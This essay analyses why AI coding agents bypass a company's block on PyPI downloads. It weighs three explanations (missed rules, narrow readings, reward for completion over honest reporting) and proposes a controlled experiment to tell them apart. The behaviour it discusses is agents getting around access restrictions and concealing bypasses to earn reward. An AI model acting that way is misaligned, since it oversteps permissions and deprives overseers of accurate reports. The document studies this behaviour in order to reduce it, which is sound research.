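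The agent may also recognise the rule but read it too narrowly. It might take "PyPI is blocked" to forbid one website, when the company meant to forbid all unreviewed packages. OpenAI similarly says that its models sometimes assume an action is allowed unless an instruction clearly prohibits it. Narrow reading would explain why more specific rules help, but they could also help because agents fail to notice vague ones.

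Training may also have taught agents to favour finishing over stopping. If a training task gives a reward only when the final program passes its tests, an agent gets full reward for an undetected bypass but none for an honest report. OpenAI lists overeagerness to complete the task as a cause of misaligned behaviour, and penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training. GPT-6 Astra's better results on tests that OpenAI built after training suggest that training can reduce workarounds. These results don't prove that earlier training caused the workarounds, because the models differ in many other ways.

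The success of "stop and report" fits all three explanations, because the instruction signals that a restriction matters, leaves less room for a narrow reading, and makes a report part of the task. No single explanation probably covers every case, since the same agent could miss one rule and misread another.

### An experiment that would separate them

A better test would change these features one at a time. It could use the blocked download as the task, but the user would have to ask for a working installation of openpyxl itself. An Excel file is a compressed set of XML files, so a capable agent could write one without the package.

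The experiment would vary three things:

- The denial could be a bare 403 error, a message that PyPI is blocked, or a message that agents may install only reviewed packages, whatever the source.
- The company index could either contain openpyxl or lack it, which determines whether a permitted solution exists.
- The agent's instructions could accept only a working installation, or also accept an accurate report when no permitted route exists.

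These give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 conditions. The model, harness and time limit would stay the same. Researchers would read each transcript, classify the agent's responses and check its final message for accuracy. They would also have to separate pip's automatic retries from the agent's own, which wasn't possible from the network logs in *Permission Denied*.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't recognise the rule | Bypasses fall sharply once the message says that PyPI is blocked, even if only an installation counts as success |
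| The agent reads the rule too narrowly | That message has little effect, but stating the rule's full scope has a large one |
| The agent values completion over stopping | Bypasses stay common with every message when no permitted solution exists, but fall when a report counts as success |

Detecting a fall in bypasses from 20% to 10% would take about 200 runs in each condition, or 2,400 per model, at 80% power and a 5% significance level. Detecting a change in rarer bypasses would take many more runs. An agent that never bypassed the restriction in 200 runs could still have a true bypass rate as high as about 1.5%.

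The researchers should add a condition in which the proxy fails once and then works. An agent that reports every error immediately would look safe in the other conditions without a permitted solution, but would be of little use in ordinary work.

Changing an agent's instructions can show whether it responds to a different definition of success, but not how it acquired its preferences. Testing the role of training directly would require training two copies of the same open model, rewarding one only for finished tasks and the other for both finished tasks and accurate reports when no permitted solution exists. If the first copy then bypassed unfamiliar restrictions more often, the difference in rewards would be the likely cause.
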